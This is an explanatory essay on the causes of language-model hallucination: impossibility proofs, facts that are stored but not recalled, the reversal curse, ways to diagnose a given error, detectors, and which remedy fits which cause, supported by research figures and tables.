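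Their first proof is a diagonal argument, the method that Georg Cantor used to show that some infinite sets are larger than others. List all the models in some class, at every stage of training, as $h_0, h_1, h_2, \ldots$, and list all prompts as $s_0, s_1, s_2, \ldots$. Then define the truth so that each model is wrong on the prompt with its own number:

$$f(s_i) \ne h_i(s_i).$$

Every model on the list now makes at least one error. The proof of the second theorem makes $f(s_i)$ differ from the outputs of all models $h_0$ to $h_i$. Model $h_k$ is then wrong on $s_k$ and on every prompt after it, so it makes infinitely many errors. A third theorem applies the same reasoning to any single computable model.

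*On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* gives its own proof of the second theorem, and that proof contains a mistake. For prompt $s_k$, it contradicts the model numbered

$$i_k = k \bmod (k+1),$$

that is, the remainder after dividing $k$ by $k+1$. The proof assumes that every model's number comes up infinitely often. But $k$ is smaller than $k+1$, so the remainder is always $k$ itself. Each model is contradicted only once, and the proof merely repeats the first theorem.

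The theorem is true, and its proof is easy to repair by contradicting the models in the order 0, 0, 1, 0, 1, 2, 0, 1, 2, 3 and so on, which returns to every model infinitely often. But a model can be contradicted infinitely many times and still only rarely. In the first million prompts, this order contradicts model 0 only about 1,400 times, or 0.14 per cent of the time.

The diagonal proofs are correct, but the "truth" in them is a function built to contradict the models. They don't imply that real facts, such as people's birthdays, form such a function. The function is also computable, so some program answers all of its prompts correctly. The theorem shows only that no single training procedure succeeds for every possible $f$.

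Some of these results also concern missing data more than computation. In an example from Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli, a model trains on the order of some items and must then predict which of two new items comes first. The proof defines the true order as the opposite of the model's answer. This is possible because the training data contain no information about the new items, just as Model A's training data contain none about Holdner's birthday.

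*On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* also uses undecidability to prove that a model must give infinitely many wrong answers to the halting problem, which asks whether a given program will eventually stop. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm answers this correctly for every program. If a model gave only finitely many wrong answers, adding a table of corrections would produce an algorithm that is always right, which contradicts Turing's result.

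This proof is sound, but it requires the model to output 0 or 1 every time. A model could instead run the program for up to an hour and answer "stops" if the program stops, "never stops" if the program returns exactly to an earlier state, and "I don't know" otherwise. It would never make a false statement, though it would leave infinitely many questions unanswered. The paper acknowledges this option, noting that refusing to answer "reveals incompleteness".

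Abstention is also a problem for the diagonal proofs. Under the formal definition of Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli, "I don't know" counts as a hallucination whenever the correct output is something else. But in their discussion, they write that a model that never answers "will never hallucinate". They add that a model that answers some unseen questions will hallucinate in *some* formal world, which is much weaker than the claim in their title.

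Suzuki, He and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible*, accept the impossibility result but argue in their subtitle that it "cannot explain practical LLM issues". Even if infinitely many prompts are possible, some finite set accounts for 99.9 per cent of what people ask. A table of correct answers to that set would be wrong at most 0.1 per cent of the time. Filling the table could take an impossible amount of data, but that would be a problem of data rather than computability.

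Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli also tried to demonstrate their theory by asking models to list every string of a given length made from the letters a and b. The number of strings doubles with each extra letter, so listing all the strings soon takes more computation than is feasible. But all five models they tested (including three versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4) already failed at seven letters. That list has only 128 strings and 896 characters, far less than the models could write. As with the Sudoku results, the task was much too small for computational hardness to have caused the failures.

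### How much everyday error this explains

Nobody appears to have measured what share of ordinary false answers computational hardness causes, but it is probably very small. When DeepSeek-V3 gave three wrong dates for Adam Kalai's birthday, no calculation could have given it the right one. Most questions about dates, titles, places and people likewise depend on a fact that the model either has or doesn't have, or sometimes on a short chain of such facts.

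Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli note that their work doesn't explain errors on problems that a model has the computational power to solve, and nearly all everyday factual questions are of this kind. Kalai also gives hardness little weight. In a March 2026 lecture at MIT, recorded in *Hallucinations and How to Mitigate Them* (Horokh and Rizzo, 2026), he attributed hallucination to unlearnable facts and to the incentives in evaluations. He didn't discuss computational hardness, although the course was about cryptography and machine learning.

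Computational hardness matters more when people use a model to solve problems than when they ask it for facts. They may ask it to find the best possible delivery schedule, determine whether a large program can ever crash, or check a long set of rules for contradictions. Large enough instances of these problems are infeasible or undecidable, so a model's confident answer may be a guess. But current models usually fail before hardness becomes the obstacle, on smaller instances that an ordinary program could solve.

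A birthday can also be implied by scattered clues, such as a person's age in one article and a party in another. Combining them takes very little computation. If a model has stored all the clues and still gives the wrong date, it more likely failed to retrieve them.

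## Facts that are stored but not recalled

A model can also fail to retrieve a single fact that it has stored. A fourth hypothetical model, D, has training data that include a short biography of Mia Holdner. Given the biography up to the words "was born on", D continues with "1 April". When someone asks for her birthday without that text, D answers "9 October". This wrong answer is a recall failure, because the training data included the date and the parameters hold it.

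In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) measured how often language models fail to recall facts they have stored. They conclude that these failures, rather than missing knowledge, now cause most of leading models' errors on facts from Wikipedia.

### Separate tests for storage and recall

The WikiProfile benchmark contains 2,150 facts, with ten questions about each. One fact is that the bassist Bobby Paterson formed the Scottish band Love and Money with three former members of another group.

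Two questions test storage. Both show the model the opening of the Wikipedia article, about 100 words long and cut off just before Paterson's name. One has the model continue the text, and the other asks for the bassist's name. Four more questions test recall without the article. Two direct questions ask for the bassist, and two reverse questions ask for the band. Each type appears once in the article's wording and once in everyday language. The last four questions are multiple-choice versions of the recall questions.

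Calderon and colleagues put these questions to 13 models released in 2025, eight times each, with and without reasoning. The grade of a question $q$ is

$$g(q) = \frac{\text{correct answers}}{\text{correct answers} + \text{incorrect answers}},$$

which leaves out refusals and partly correct answers. A model passes if the grade is above 0.5. A fact counts as encoded if the model passes at least one of the two storage questions without reasoning. It counts as known only if the model passes all four recall questions.

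Combining these tests gives five profiles. The table shows the percentage of facts in each profile for five of the models.

| Model | Not encoded, not known | Encoded, never recalled | Encoded, recalled only with reasoning | Encoded, recalled directly | Not encoded, known with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1.6 | 10.9 | 14.9 | 72.2 | 0.3 |
| GPT-5 | 4.0 | 12.2 | 21.5 | 61.6 | 0.8 |
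| GPT-5.2 | 6.8 | 17.6 | 17.9 | 56.6 | 1.0 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 23.1 | 31.6 | 8.6 | 36.2 | 0.5 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 85.2 | 13.0 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.5 |

GPT-5 and the Gemini 3 models encoded 95 to 98 per cent of the facts, but without reasoning they could not recall between a quarter and a third of all facts despite having encoded them. Even with reasoning, 75 per cent of the facts that GPT-5 got wrong and 87 per cent of those that Gemini 3 Pro got wrong were encoded but not recalled.

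Rare facts were harder to recall than to store. Gemini 3 Pro encoded 94.5 per cent of the facts from the least-viewed fifth of pages and 99.5 per cent of those from the most-viewed fifth. It directly recalled 63.3 per cent of the encoded facts in the first group and 84.6 per cent in the second. Some of the errors that studies of rare facts attribute to missing data or limited capacity may therefore be recall failures.

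In the Gemma 3 family, encoding failures fell from 85 to 23 per cent as size rose from 1 billion to 27 billion parameters, while recall failures became more common. Figures from Calderon and colleagues suggest that recall also improved, since the smallest model directly recalled 6 per cent of the facts it had encoded and the largest recalled 47 per cent. Recall failures rose as a share of all facts because the larger models had encoded many more facts that they could fail to recall. Calderon and colleagues interpret the results differently, as a sign that a larger model stores more without necessarily recalling better.

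### How much the scoring rules contribute

The storage test is much easier to pass than the recall test because it requires only one correct answer out of two, while the recall test requires four out of four. If a model had a 90 per cent chance of answering any question correctly, independently of the others, it would be counted as encoding 99 per cent of the facts but knowing only 66 per cent, even though it was equally good at both kinds of question. In practice, results for the same fact are correlated, which makes the effect smaller, but part of the reported gap must come from the different pass requirements.

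The measured recall rate also depends on the direction of the questions. Both storage questions, like the direct questions, ask for the object of the fact, so they don't test whether the model has stored the link in the other direction. GPT-5 passed both direct questions for 82.9 per cent of the facts it had encoded, both reverse questions for 74 per cent, and all four for about 65 per cent. Slightly more than half of its failures to recall encoded facts directly would disappear if the test used only direct questions.

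A long passage may also let a model infer an answer that it hasn't fully stored. Calderon and colleagues had another model select facts that the passage doesn't give away, and they switched reasoning off for the storage test. The smallest Gemma model encoded only 14 per cent of the facts, so most passages don't reveal the answer to a weak model. But a stronger model can infer more from a band's home city, decade and earlier members. If it has already narrowed the bassist down to a few candidates, these clues may settle the choice. The fact would then count as encoded even though the model had stored it only partially, perhaps for lack of capacity. Running the storage test on passages about invented people would show how often a model can infer the answer from context alone.

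Using Wikipedia raises the encoding rate, because developers tend to give it priority in training data and even the facts on its least-viewed pages are much better documented than a stranger's birthday. Calderon and colleagues acknowledge that their findings may not hold for other text. A model could encode 95 per cent of the facts in WikiProfile without ever having encountered most of the birthdays in the register.

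The results hold up well against other sources of error. The leading models still encoded nearly all the facts when the pass mark rose from 0.5 to 0.99, and at every pass mark tested, they could recall more than 10 per cent of the facts only with reasoning. A second grader based on GPT-5 agreed with the original, based on Gemini 2.5 Pro, on 98.2 per cent of 4,160 answers. Three ways of treating partial answers gave similar profiles. The researchers also checked 237 suspicious facts by hand and removed 43. These checks address noise and grading but do not vary the one-of-two and four-of-four rules.

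### The reversal curse

Berglund, Tong and colleagues found in *The Reversal Curse* (2023) that a model trained on "A is B" often can't answer a question that requires "B is A". They asked GPT-4 for the parents of 1,000 celebrities, and it answered correctly 79 per cent of the time. When they gave it the parents' names, it identified the celebrity child only 33 per cent of the time. For instance, it named Mary Lee Pfeiffer as Tom Cruise's mother but couldn't name Tom Cruise as her son.

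Because the GPT-4 training data are secret, Berglund and colleagues treat that result as tentative. Their controlled experiment is stronger evidence. They fine-tuned GPT-3 on invented facts, such as "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'", using 30 paraphrases of each fact that all kept the name and description in the same order.

| Order in training | Accuracy in the same order | Accuracy in reverse |
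|---|---|---|
| Name, then description | 50.0% | 0.0% |
| Description, then name | 96.7% | 0.1% |

When the name came before the description in training, prompting with the description made the correct name no more likely than a random one. The models can reverse a statement that appears in the prompt, so they have no general trouble with the logic.

Only some facts have a valid reversal. *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) defines the reversal curse for a relation and its proper inverse, such as "mother of" and "child of". About 2,740 people in the register share Holdner's birthday, so a model that answers "Who was born on 1 April?" with another of their names isn't showing the reversal curse.

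Calderon and colleagues tested 13 models for the reversal curse, with and without multiple-choice options. Without options, 12 of the models did worse on reverse questions than on direct ones. With four options, nine did better on the reverse questions and the other four did about equally well on both. They infer that the models have stored the association in both directions but have difficulty recalling it in reverse.

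However, a model can answer the multiple-choice version even if it can only recall dates from names, and not names from dates. Suppose the question is which of four people was born on 1 April. The model can recall all four birthdays and choose the person whose birthday matches. A correct answer shows that the model has stored the fact, but not that it has stored a link from the date to the name.

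Other evidence suggests that ordinary training may never create the reverse link. *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge* (2026) proves, under simplifying assumptions, that training in one direction leaves the weights needed for the other direction at zero. The training objective also matters. In *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023), GLM, which has a different training objective from Llama, scored about 80 per cent on a reversal task where Llama scored zero. Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues greatly improved performance on reversal tasks in *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse* (2024) by also training on text with the word order reversed but names left intact. *Is the Reversal Curse a Binding Problem?* (2025) conjectures more generally that the curse arises because models represent the same concept inconsistently.

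These findings don't rule out recall failures in the WikiProfile models. Berglund and colleagues trained their models on each test fact in only one order, whereas web text often states a fact in both. GPT-5 answered 74 per cent of reverse questions correctly, so it has usable links in that direction for most of the facts. For the rest, the link may be missing or just hard to reach, and we can't tell which from the multiple-choice results.

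### Answers that a model ranks first but never gives

Researchers can also look for stored facts in a model's internal activations, the numbers it computes on the way to an answer. Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) did this in *Inside-Out* for three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. They used roughly 1,700 questions about spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors, sampled 1,000 answers to each, and added the true answer if it wasn't among them.

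"Inside-Out: Hidden Factual Knowledge in LLMs" defines a model's knowledge of a fact as the share of pairs of right and wrong answers in which the right answer gets the higher score. Some scores came from the model's output, such as the probability of the answer or the probability of "True" when the model judges whether the answer is correct. Another came from a probe, a simple classifier trained to predict from the model's activations whether an answer is right. If the probe ranks answers better than every output-based score, the model has what the paper calls hidden knowledge.

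The probe ranked answers better for all three models and all four types of question. The average relative gap was 40 per cent, ranging from 14 per cent for Llama 3 to 57 per cent for Gemma 2. When the researchers asked Gemma 2 who makes the Volvo B58, a bus, it gave "BMW" a probability of 0.76 and "Volvo" only 0.01, probably because BMW makes an engine called the B58. The probe ranked "Volvo Buses" and "Volvo" above every wrong answer.

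In 7 to 9 per cent of questions, depending on the criterion, the probe ranked the true answer first even though it never appeared in 1,000 samples. This limits what repeated sampling can achieve. Choosing the sampled answer with the highest probe score raised accuracy from 21.2 to 23.7 per cent, but accuracy would have reached 32.0 per cent if the true answer had always been among the candidates.

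Ranking candidates takes less information than producing an answer, though. Picking one answer out of 100 takes at most 6.6 bits, while naming one of a million people takes about 20. A partially stored fact can therefore contain enough information for the probe to recognise the right answer but too little for the model to generate it. Some hidden knowledge may be of this kind, rather than complete facts that the model can't recall. The study also used small models and only one phrasing of each question.

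### Stored in the wrong place

In a 2023 experiment, Allen-Zhu and Li trained models from scratch on biographies of 100,000 invented people, so they knew exactly what the training data contained. They then fine-tuned the models on questions and answers about half of these people and tested them on questions about the other half.

When trained on one biography per person, the models learned the text almost perfectly but answered only 9.7 per cent of the test questions correctly. Neither more repetition nor more capacity solved the problem. A model with almost 7,000 parameters per person still failed after 1,350 passes through the biographies. Accuracy rose to 96.6 per cent when the models were trained on five biographies per person that gave the same facts in different words and varying sentence order.

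Probes showed where the difference came from. In the single biographies, the employer always came after the birth date, birth city, university and major. A probe could predict the employer only 2 per cent of the time until just before the employer's name, when accuracy jumped to nearly 100 per cent. The model had apparently linked the employer to the earlier details as well as to the person's name, so the person's name alone wasn't enough to retrieve it. After training on five varied biographies, the probe was almost always right as soon as the model had processed the person's name. Birth dates were an exception in the single biographies, where they came straight after the person's name and the models answered a third of the questions about them correctly.

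Allen-Zhu and Li also improved accuracy by mixing questions about half of the people into the original training. Accuracy on the other half then reached 86.6 per cent, even with only one biography per person. Varying the biographies of some people made facts about the others easier to extract too.

Model D could have learned Holdner's birthday in the same way, as a continuation of the rest of her biography. It would then produce the date when given that text, but not when given only her name.

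### Why reasoning recovers some facts

Reasoning helped the models on WikiProfile even though the questions don't require several steps. In models trained to reason, reasoning recovered 40 to 65 per cent of the facts they had encoded but couldn't recall directly. It recovered at most about 20 per cent of the facts they hadn't encoded, which suggests that it mainly improves access to stored facts. Calderon and colleagues also rule out more varied guessing as the explanation, because the models gave correct answers more consistently.

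The benefit was smaller for models without such training. Gemma 3 27B recovered about 21 per cent when Calderon and colleagues prompted it to write out its steps. The recovery figures leave out facts that a model recalled without reasoning but got wrong with it, so the net gain is slightly smaller.

To separate the effect of extra computation from that of the words in the reasoning, Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking to Recall*, replaced Gemini 2.5 Flash's reasoning with the sentence "Let me think", repeated until the text was as long as the original. Accuracy rose from 20.6 to 26.2 per cent on SimpleQA-Verified, a set of difficult factual questions, and from 45.7 to 55.4 per cent on a set of simpler ones. Repeating the sentence helped more than writing it once, so the gain didn't come only from switching the model into its reasoning mode. But on SimpleQA-Verified, the benefit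 peaked at about 2,000 tokens.

The content of the reasoning also helped. The researchers took the facts that the model had recalled while reasoning, removed any that revealed the answer, and gave the model the rest with reasoning switched off. The model did better with these facts than with meaningless text of similar length. For example, it couldn't name the tenth king of Nepal when asked directly, but it could when given a list of the first nine.

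This way of recalling facts can also lead to wrong answers, because the model may recall false facts. On the simpler questions, the final answer was right 71.1 per cent of the time when all the recalled facts that the researchers could check were true, and 32.2 per cent of the time when at least one was false. Part of the difference arises because hard questions produce both more false facts and more wrong answers, but a smaller gap remained when the researchers compared answers to the same question.

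Current models may not make full use of reasoning to recall facts. *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* (2026) reports that models don't do their best reasoning by default on questions that require recall.

### Where recall failure belongs

The data explanation has the best experimental support. Allen-Zhu and Li removed nearly all the failures by varying the wording and order of the same facts, and Berglund and colleagues produced failures by keeping the order fixed. The explanation also fits the weak recall of rare facts, which probably appear in fewer forms. Calderon and colleagues compared questions in Wikipedia's wording with questions in everyday language and found no significant difference in any of 104 comparisons. That is evidence against a simple sensitivity to phrasing, but both versions of the questions leave out the surrounding article, which the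 model may need as context.

Extra computation also helps, even when the added words are meaningless, which suggests a limit on what a model can retrieve in one pass through its layers. But Allen-Zhu and Li's models answered 96.6 per cent of questions without reasoning after training on varied text, so the architecture could represent those facts in an accessible form. Training on single biographies didn't produce that form. This doesn't show that a model can make every fact on the web accessible from every direction in one pass. Lu and colleagues found that reverse facts take up extra capacity, so a model with too little capacity might store facts in only one direction.

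Under the resource test, Model D's error has more than one possible cause. Training on differently worded biographies of Holdner or letting the model reason before it answers might fix it, but more copies of the same biography probably wouldn't. Recall failure is better treated as a separate category because it can result from the data, the capacity or the computation available for answering. Outsiders usually can't tell which of these caused a commercial model's error, because they can't check how often, in what words and in which order the fact appeared in the training data.

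## How to tell which cause is at work

An investigator with access to the training data can usually narrow down the cause of a wrong answer by asking five questions in order. Was the fact in the training data, and how often? Can the model reproduce it in its original context? Does a larger model trained on the same data get it right? Does more reasoning help? Does giving the model the fact or a tool help? Most possible results have more than one explanation, so the investigator has to interpret them together.

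### Searching the training data

Infini-gram, a search engine for very large collections of text, can count how often a phrase occurs in trillions of tokens. It lists every position in the corpus and sorts the list alphabetically by the text that starts there, so all copies of a phrase are next to each other in the list. A binary search, which halves the list at each step, finds the first and last copy, and the distance between them gives the count. In a list of 4.6 trillion positions, finding either copy takes about 42 steps.

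*OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) uses infini-gram to trace a model's answers back to its training text. It covers three OLMo models from the Allen Institute for AI, which publishes all their training data. The 32-billion-parameter model's data contains 3.2 billion documents. The tool finds the longest passages of an answer that also occur word for word in the data, keeps the most distinctive ones and shows up to ten documents for each. This takes about 4.5 seconds for an average answer.

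OLMoTrace searches the training data for what the model wrote. If the model gives Mia Holdner's birthday as 9 October, the tool can find a document that states this false date, which would point to an error in the data. The investigator has to search separately to find out whether the data contain the true date. Liu and colleagues also warn that a matching document didn't necessarily cause the answer.

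Exact matching misses paraphrases. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) measured this problem in computer code by renaming variables. OLMoTrace, which relies on exact matching, found the source of 7-token passages better than a rival method, but it did much worse on passages of more than 15 tokens because every changed name interrupts the match. Exact matching can also miss a birthday, since a document may give the date as "April 1st" or "01/04", or mention a party on April Fools' Day. Searching for the person's name alone and then reading the documents is safer, though a common name will also return documents about other people.

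If a careful search of the training data finds no statement of the date and no clues that imply it, the cause is missing data. Hundreds of mentions rule that out. A handful of mentions leaves the cause unclear, because models often fail to retain facts that appear only a few times. Wording also matters, because a model trained on many copies of one biography can still be unable to recall a date when asked directly. The singleton rate can't show whether a particular date is missing, because it only estimates how many answers are missing from the data.

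For closed models, the investigator can only search text similar to the training data. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Infini-gram mini*, made 46 terabytes of text searchable through a public website. The collection includes two open training sets and three early-2025 releases of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. If the fact turns up there, a developer could have included it but may have filtered it out. If it doesn't, that is weak evidence that the training data lacked it, because the three releases make up only about 3 per cent of Common Crawl and developers also use other text.

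### Testing storage and capacity

Calderon and colleagues' storage test, which gives the model the original text up to the missing fact, also works on closed models. If the model completes the text correctly, it has probably stored the fact, so its wrong answer to the direct question is a recall failure. Storing the fact also implies that it was in the training data, even if nobody can search that data. The model's reasoning has to be turned off for this test, because otherwise it might work out the answer from other facts.

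Failing the test doesn't show whether the cause is missing data or limited capacity. The investigator may also have picked the wrong passage, since the model might have learned the fact from a different document.

If the fact was in the data but the model can't reproduce it, the next step is to try a larger model. Commercial model families rarely allow a fair comparison, because the larger models have usually been trained on more text as well. The three OLMo models allow a fairer one because they share their pretraining data, although their later training differs slightly. Even with identical data, a larger model may succeed because it recalls facts better or has more layers. Its success is therefore evidence of a storage shortage only if the smaller model also failed the storage test.

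If the larger model also fails to learn the fact, limited capacity may still be the cause, because an even larger model might succeed. If the small model learns the fact after more passes through the same data, it had enough capacity and needed more training.

Someone who can train models can also keep a model's size fixed and vary the number of facts competing for its capacity, as Wang and colleagues did with invented facts. They looked for signs of limited capacity only in errors on facts the model had seen, because unseen facts also lower overall accuracy. They asked about the seen facts in several forms to check that an error wasn't specific to one phrasing.

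### Separating recall from reasoning

More reasoning can help a model retrieve a stored fact, and it also lets the model carry out steps that don't fit into one pass through its layers. To separate these effects, the investigator can ask the model individually for each fact needed to answer the question. If the model gets one wrong, the problem lies with that fact. The problem is in combining the facts if the model gets them all right but still answers the full question wrongly.

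*Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Hu, Tong and colleagues, 2026) applied this method to 2,925 questions about pairs of similar scientists. Each question gives a description that fits both scientists, then adds a fact that rules one of them out. For example, a description of a physicist who did not formulate special relativity fits Enrico Fermi but not Albert Einstein. Two separate questions, or probes, test what the model knows about that fact for each scientist. In another condition, the prompt includes both scientists' profiles.

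| Model | Reasoning | Wrong answers | Share of wrong answers with both probes right | Wrong answers with profiles supplied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Low | 23.9% | 60.7% | 0.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | High | 6.2% | 36.3% | 0 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | Off | 37.2% | 55.1% | 3.4% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | On | 10.6% | 45.3% | 0 |
| GPT-5.2 | Low | 11.8% | 57.6% | 0 |
| GPT-5.2 | High | 10.3% | 53.0% | 0 |
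| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Low | 2.5% | 78.1% | 0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | High | 3.1% | 80.4% | 0 |

Gemini's results aren't directly comparable with the others because Gemini helped to write the questions.

Hu and colleagues conclude that many of the errors aren't due to missing facts alone, because the models failed both probes in at most 5.5 per cent of their wrong answers. This figure may understate the role of missing knowledge, since one missing fact can be enough to cause an error. Claude failed at least one probe in 39 per cent of its wrong answers with low reasoning and 64 per cent with high reasoning.

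The results also show why an improvement with reasoning is hard to interpret, because reasoning helped Claude both to recall single facts and to use them. With more reasoning, the share of questions for which it answered both probes correctly rose from 76 to 86 per cent, and its errors on such questions fell from 424 to 66.

Hu and colleagues attribute the errors on known facts to strong associations in the training text, such as the one between Einstein and relativity. They acknowledge that they couldn't measure how often the associations occur or observe the models' internal processes. Every model made fewer of these errors when the wrong scientist was the more famous one, so a simple preference for famous names doesn't explain them.

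### Supplying the fact or a tool

Putting the right date in the prompt fixes the error whether the date was missing from the training data, the model lacked the capacity to store it, or the model couldn't retrieve it. A correct answer therefore doesn't show which cause was at work. A repeated error is more informative, because it shows that the model can't use the date even when it's in the prompt.

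Language models can get a question wrong even when it contains all the information needed. Hu and colleagues also wrote 500 self-contained questions about everyday choices. One asks whether to tow a trailer to an inspection pad or walk there without it, when the tester is waiting to check the trailer's brake battery. Gemini was wrong on 3.6 per cent of these questions and DeepSeek on 36.4 per cent.

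One way to test for computational hardness is to run an ordinary program on the same problem. If the program solves it in a second, hardness isn't the cause of the error. If even the best available program can't solve it in a reasonable time, hardness is a plausible cause, although someone may yet find a faster method.

### What detectors reveal about the cause

Many detectors try to spot wrong answers without knowing the right ones. One common approach is to ask the same question several times and measure how much the answers disagree. Semantic entropy does this by grouping answers that mean the same thing and computing

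$$-\sum_c p_c \log_2 p_c,$$

where $p_c$ is the probability of group $c$. It is zero if ten answers all give the same date and 3.3 bits if they give ten different dates.

*Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* uses semantic entropy to detect what it calls confabulations, which are wrong answers that change with irrelevant details such as the random seed. The paper treats errors that a model makes consistently, for instance because its training data contained a misconception, as a separate problem.

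High semantic entropy shows that a model is unsure, but not why. If Models A, B and C all spread their probability evenly over 365 dates, each has a semantic entropy of 8.5 bits. An intermediate value is also ambiguous, because a model that has narrowed a birthday down to two dates may have stored it imprecisely, or its training data may have contained only a clue.

Low semantic entropy doesn't show that an answer is right. Hu and colleagues tested detectors on Llama 3.1 8B's answers to the questions about scientists. They scored each detector by the probability that it rates a random wrong answer as more suspicious than a random right one, so guessing scores 0.5. Semantic entropy scored 0.53 on all the questions and 0.52 on those for which the model knew the relevant facts. A checker that compared the answers with the scientists' full profiles scored 0.99 on all the questions.

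Other detectors use a model's internal activations. In *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025) tested whether these activations reveal wrong answers of two kinds. They sorted the errors by blocking the flow of information from the name of the person or thing in the question and measuring how much the model's output changed. They called an error associated if the output changed a lot, as when a model claims that Barack Obama was born in Chicago, a city he has strong links to. They called it unassociated if the output changed little, as when a model names a random city for someone it has no information about.

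On Llama 3 8B, detectors scored 0.86 to 0.93 for unassociated errors but only 0.48 to 0.69 for associated ones. Cheang and colleagues conclude that a model's activations mainly reflect whether it is recalling something about the subject, not whether its answer is true.

Unassociated errors suggest that the model has little usable information about the subject, but this could be due to missing data, limited capacity or a recall failure. They made up 94 per cent of answers about the least popular subjects and 34 per cent of those about the most popular. The line between associated and unassociated answers is somewhat arbitrary. Cheang and colleagues set it at the average change for correct answers, so some correct answers also count as unassociated.

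Simhi, Herzig and colleagues (2024), in *Distinguishing Ignorance from Error in LLM Hallucinations*, tried to separate wrong answers by cause. They put each question six times to three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. If none of the answers was right, they attributed the error to ignorance. If all six were right, they changed the prompt, for example by adding typos or an instruction to be truthful, and counted any wrong answer as an error despite knowledge. After the change, the models got 4 to 24 per cent of these questions wrong.

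Errors that the models made despite knowing the answer were easier to correct than those attributed to ignorance. Adding an instruction to be factual fixed 9 to 51 per cent of the first group, but at most about 3 per cent of the second. In a follow-up paper, *HACK*, Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues (2025) adjusted the models' activations in a direction associated with correct answers, which fixed 13 to 21 per cent of the first group and 5 to 7 per cent of the second.

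However, "ignorance" here covers more than missing data. Model D, which can give Holdner's birthday only when prompted with her biography, would probably fail all six attempts even though it has stored the date. A model with too little capacity would fail them too. The 2024 study also trained a classifier on a model's activations to distinguish ignorance, errors despite knowledge and correct answers. Its accuracy was 50 to 70 per cent, compared with 33 per cent for guessing, so it is too unreliable to diagnose a single answer.

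A model's confidence doesn't show which cause is at work either. Of the errors that models made in *HACK* despite having stored the right answer, 9 to 43 per cent were made with high certainty, depending on the model, the questions and the measure of certainty. *Trust Me, I'm Wrong* (Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues, 2025) also found that models can give a wrong answer with high certainty when they have stored the right one.

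### Four wrong answers

The table applies the five tests to four hypothetical errors. The first is a wrong birthday for Mia Holdner. The second is a small model's wrong founding year for a museum, although 800 differently worded documents give the right one. The third is a wrong birthday for Holdner's father, from a model whose training data contain his name and birthday in separate registers. The fourth is a wrong decryption by a model trained on encrypted messages but not on the key.

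| Test | Holdner's birthday | Museum's founding year | Father's birthday | Decryption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is the answer in the training data? | No | Yes, often | Only as two separate facts | Not in readable form |
| Does the model reproduce it in context? | No | No | Yes, each fact separately | No |
| Does a larger model get it right? | No | Yes | Perhaps | No |
| Does reasoning help? | No | No | Yes | No |
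| What fixes it in the prompt? | The date | The year | The father's name | The key, with a decryption program |
| Likely cause | Missing data | Storage capacity | Combining facts in one pass | Computational hardness |

In the case of Holdner's birthday, the investigator should repeat the test with many people who are missing from the data, because a single correct answer from the larger model could be a lucky guess. This is especially likely if the question has only a few possible answers.

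In the museum's case, the larger model may have succeeded because it recalls facts better, but the small model's failure in the original context makes a storage problem more likely. Retraining the small model on data with fewer competing facts would test this further. If it then learns the year, it had been using its capacity for other information.

If a model gets the birthday of someone's father wrong, the investigator can run one more test by putting who the father is and when he was born in the prompt, among similar facts about other families, and switching reasoning off. If the model answers correctly, its architecture can do two lookups in one pass, so the original error comes from how training stored the facts. If it fails, the architecture may be the limit, though poor training could also explain the failure.

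The decryption gives nearly the same results as the missing birthday, but more data from the same source would eventually fix only the birthday. The investigator also has to know how strong the cipher is. If it only shifts each letter by a fixed number of places, there are just 25 keys to try, so the error must have a cause other than computational hardness.

### When two causes act together

If Holdner's row is missing from the data and the model also lacks the capacity to store it, neither more data nor more parameters alone will fix the error. An investigator who adds only the row will still get a wrong date and may wrongly rule out missing data. It is safer to keep the added row while testing a larger model.

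Averaged over many facts, adding either data or memory helps a little. In the earlier example based on Wang and colleagues' bound, the learner has seen the answers to 500 of 1,000 questions and has 830 bits of memory. Storing all 1,000 answers exactly would take 3,322 bits. The table shows the lowest possible error rate with more data, more memory or both.

| | 830 bits of memory | 3,322 bits of memory |
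|---|---|---|
| 500 answers seen | 58% | 45% |
| All 1,000 answers seen | 47% | 0 |

More memory alone lowers the error rate by 13 percentage points, and more data alone lowers it by 11. Together they lower it by 58, so more than half of the improvement requires both. An engineer who tested each change separately would greatly underestimate their combined effect.

Some errors, such as Model D's, can instead be fixed by any one of several changes, so finding one change that works doesn't show that the others would fail. A full test of data, parameters and computation needs eight versions of the experiment, one for each combination of changes. Researchers can do this with small models and invented facts, but outsiders can't do it with a commercial model because they can't change its training data or size.

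## Which remedy fits which cause

Users of a commercial model can give it a search engine, a calculator, more time to reason or an instruction to abstain when unsure. Only its developer can change its training data or number of parameters. The table shows when each remedy replaces a wrong answer with the right one.

| Remedy | Missing data | Storage shortage | Too few steps in one pass | Computational hardness | Recall failure |
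|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search or retrieval | Yes, if the fact is published | Yes, if the fact is published | Only if a source states the final answer | Only if a source states the answer | Yes |
| More text stating the fact | Yes | Sometimes | Only by storing the final answer | No | Yes, if the wording varies |
| Larger model | No | Yes | Sometimes | No | Sometimes |
| Data pruning | No | Yes, for the facts that remain | No | No | No |
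| Written reasoning | No | No | Yes | No | Often |
| Calculator or code | No | No | Yes, for calculations | Only with a key or similar help | No |

Abstention can prevent a false statement whatever the cause, but the table leaves it out because it never supplies the right answer.

### Search and retrieval

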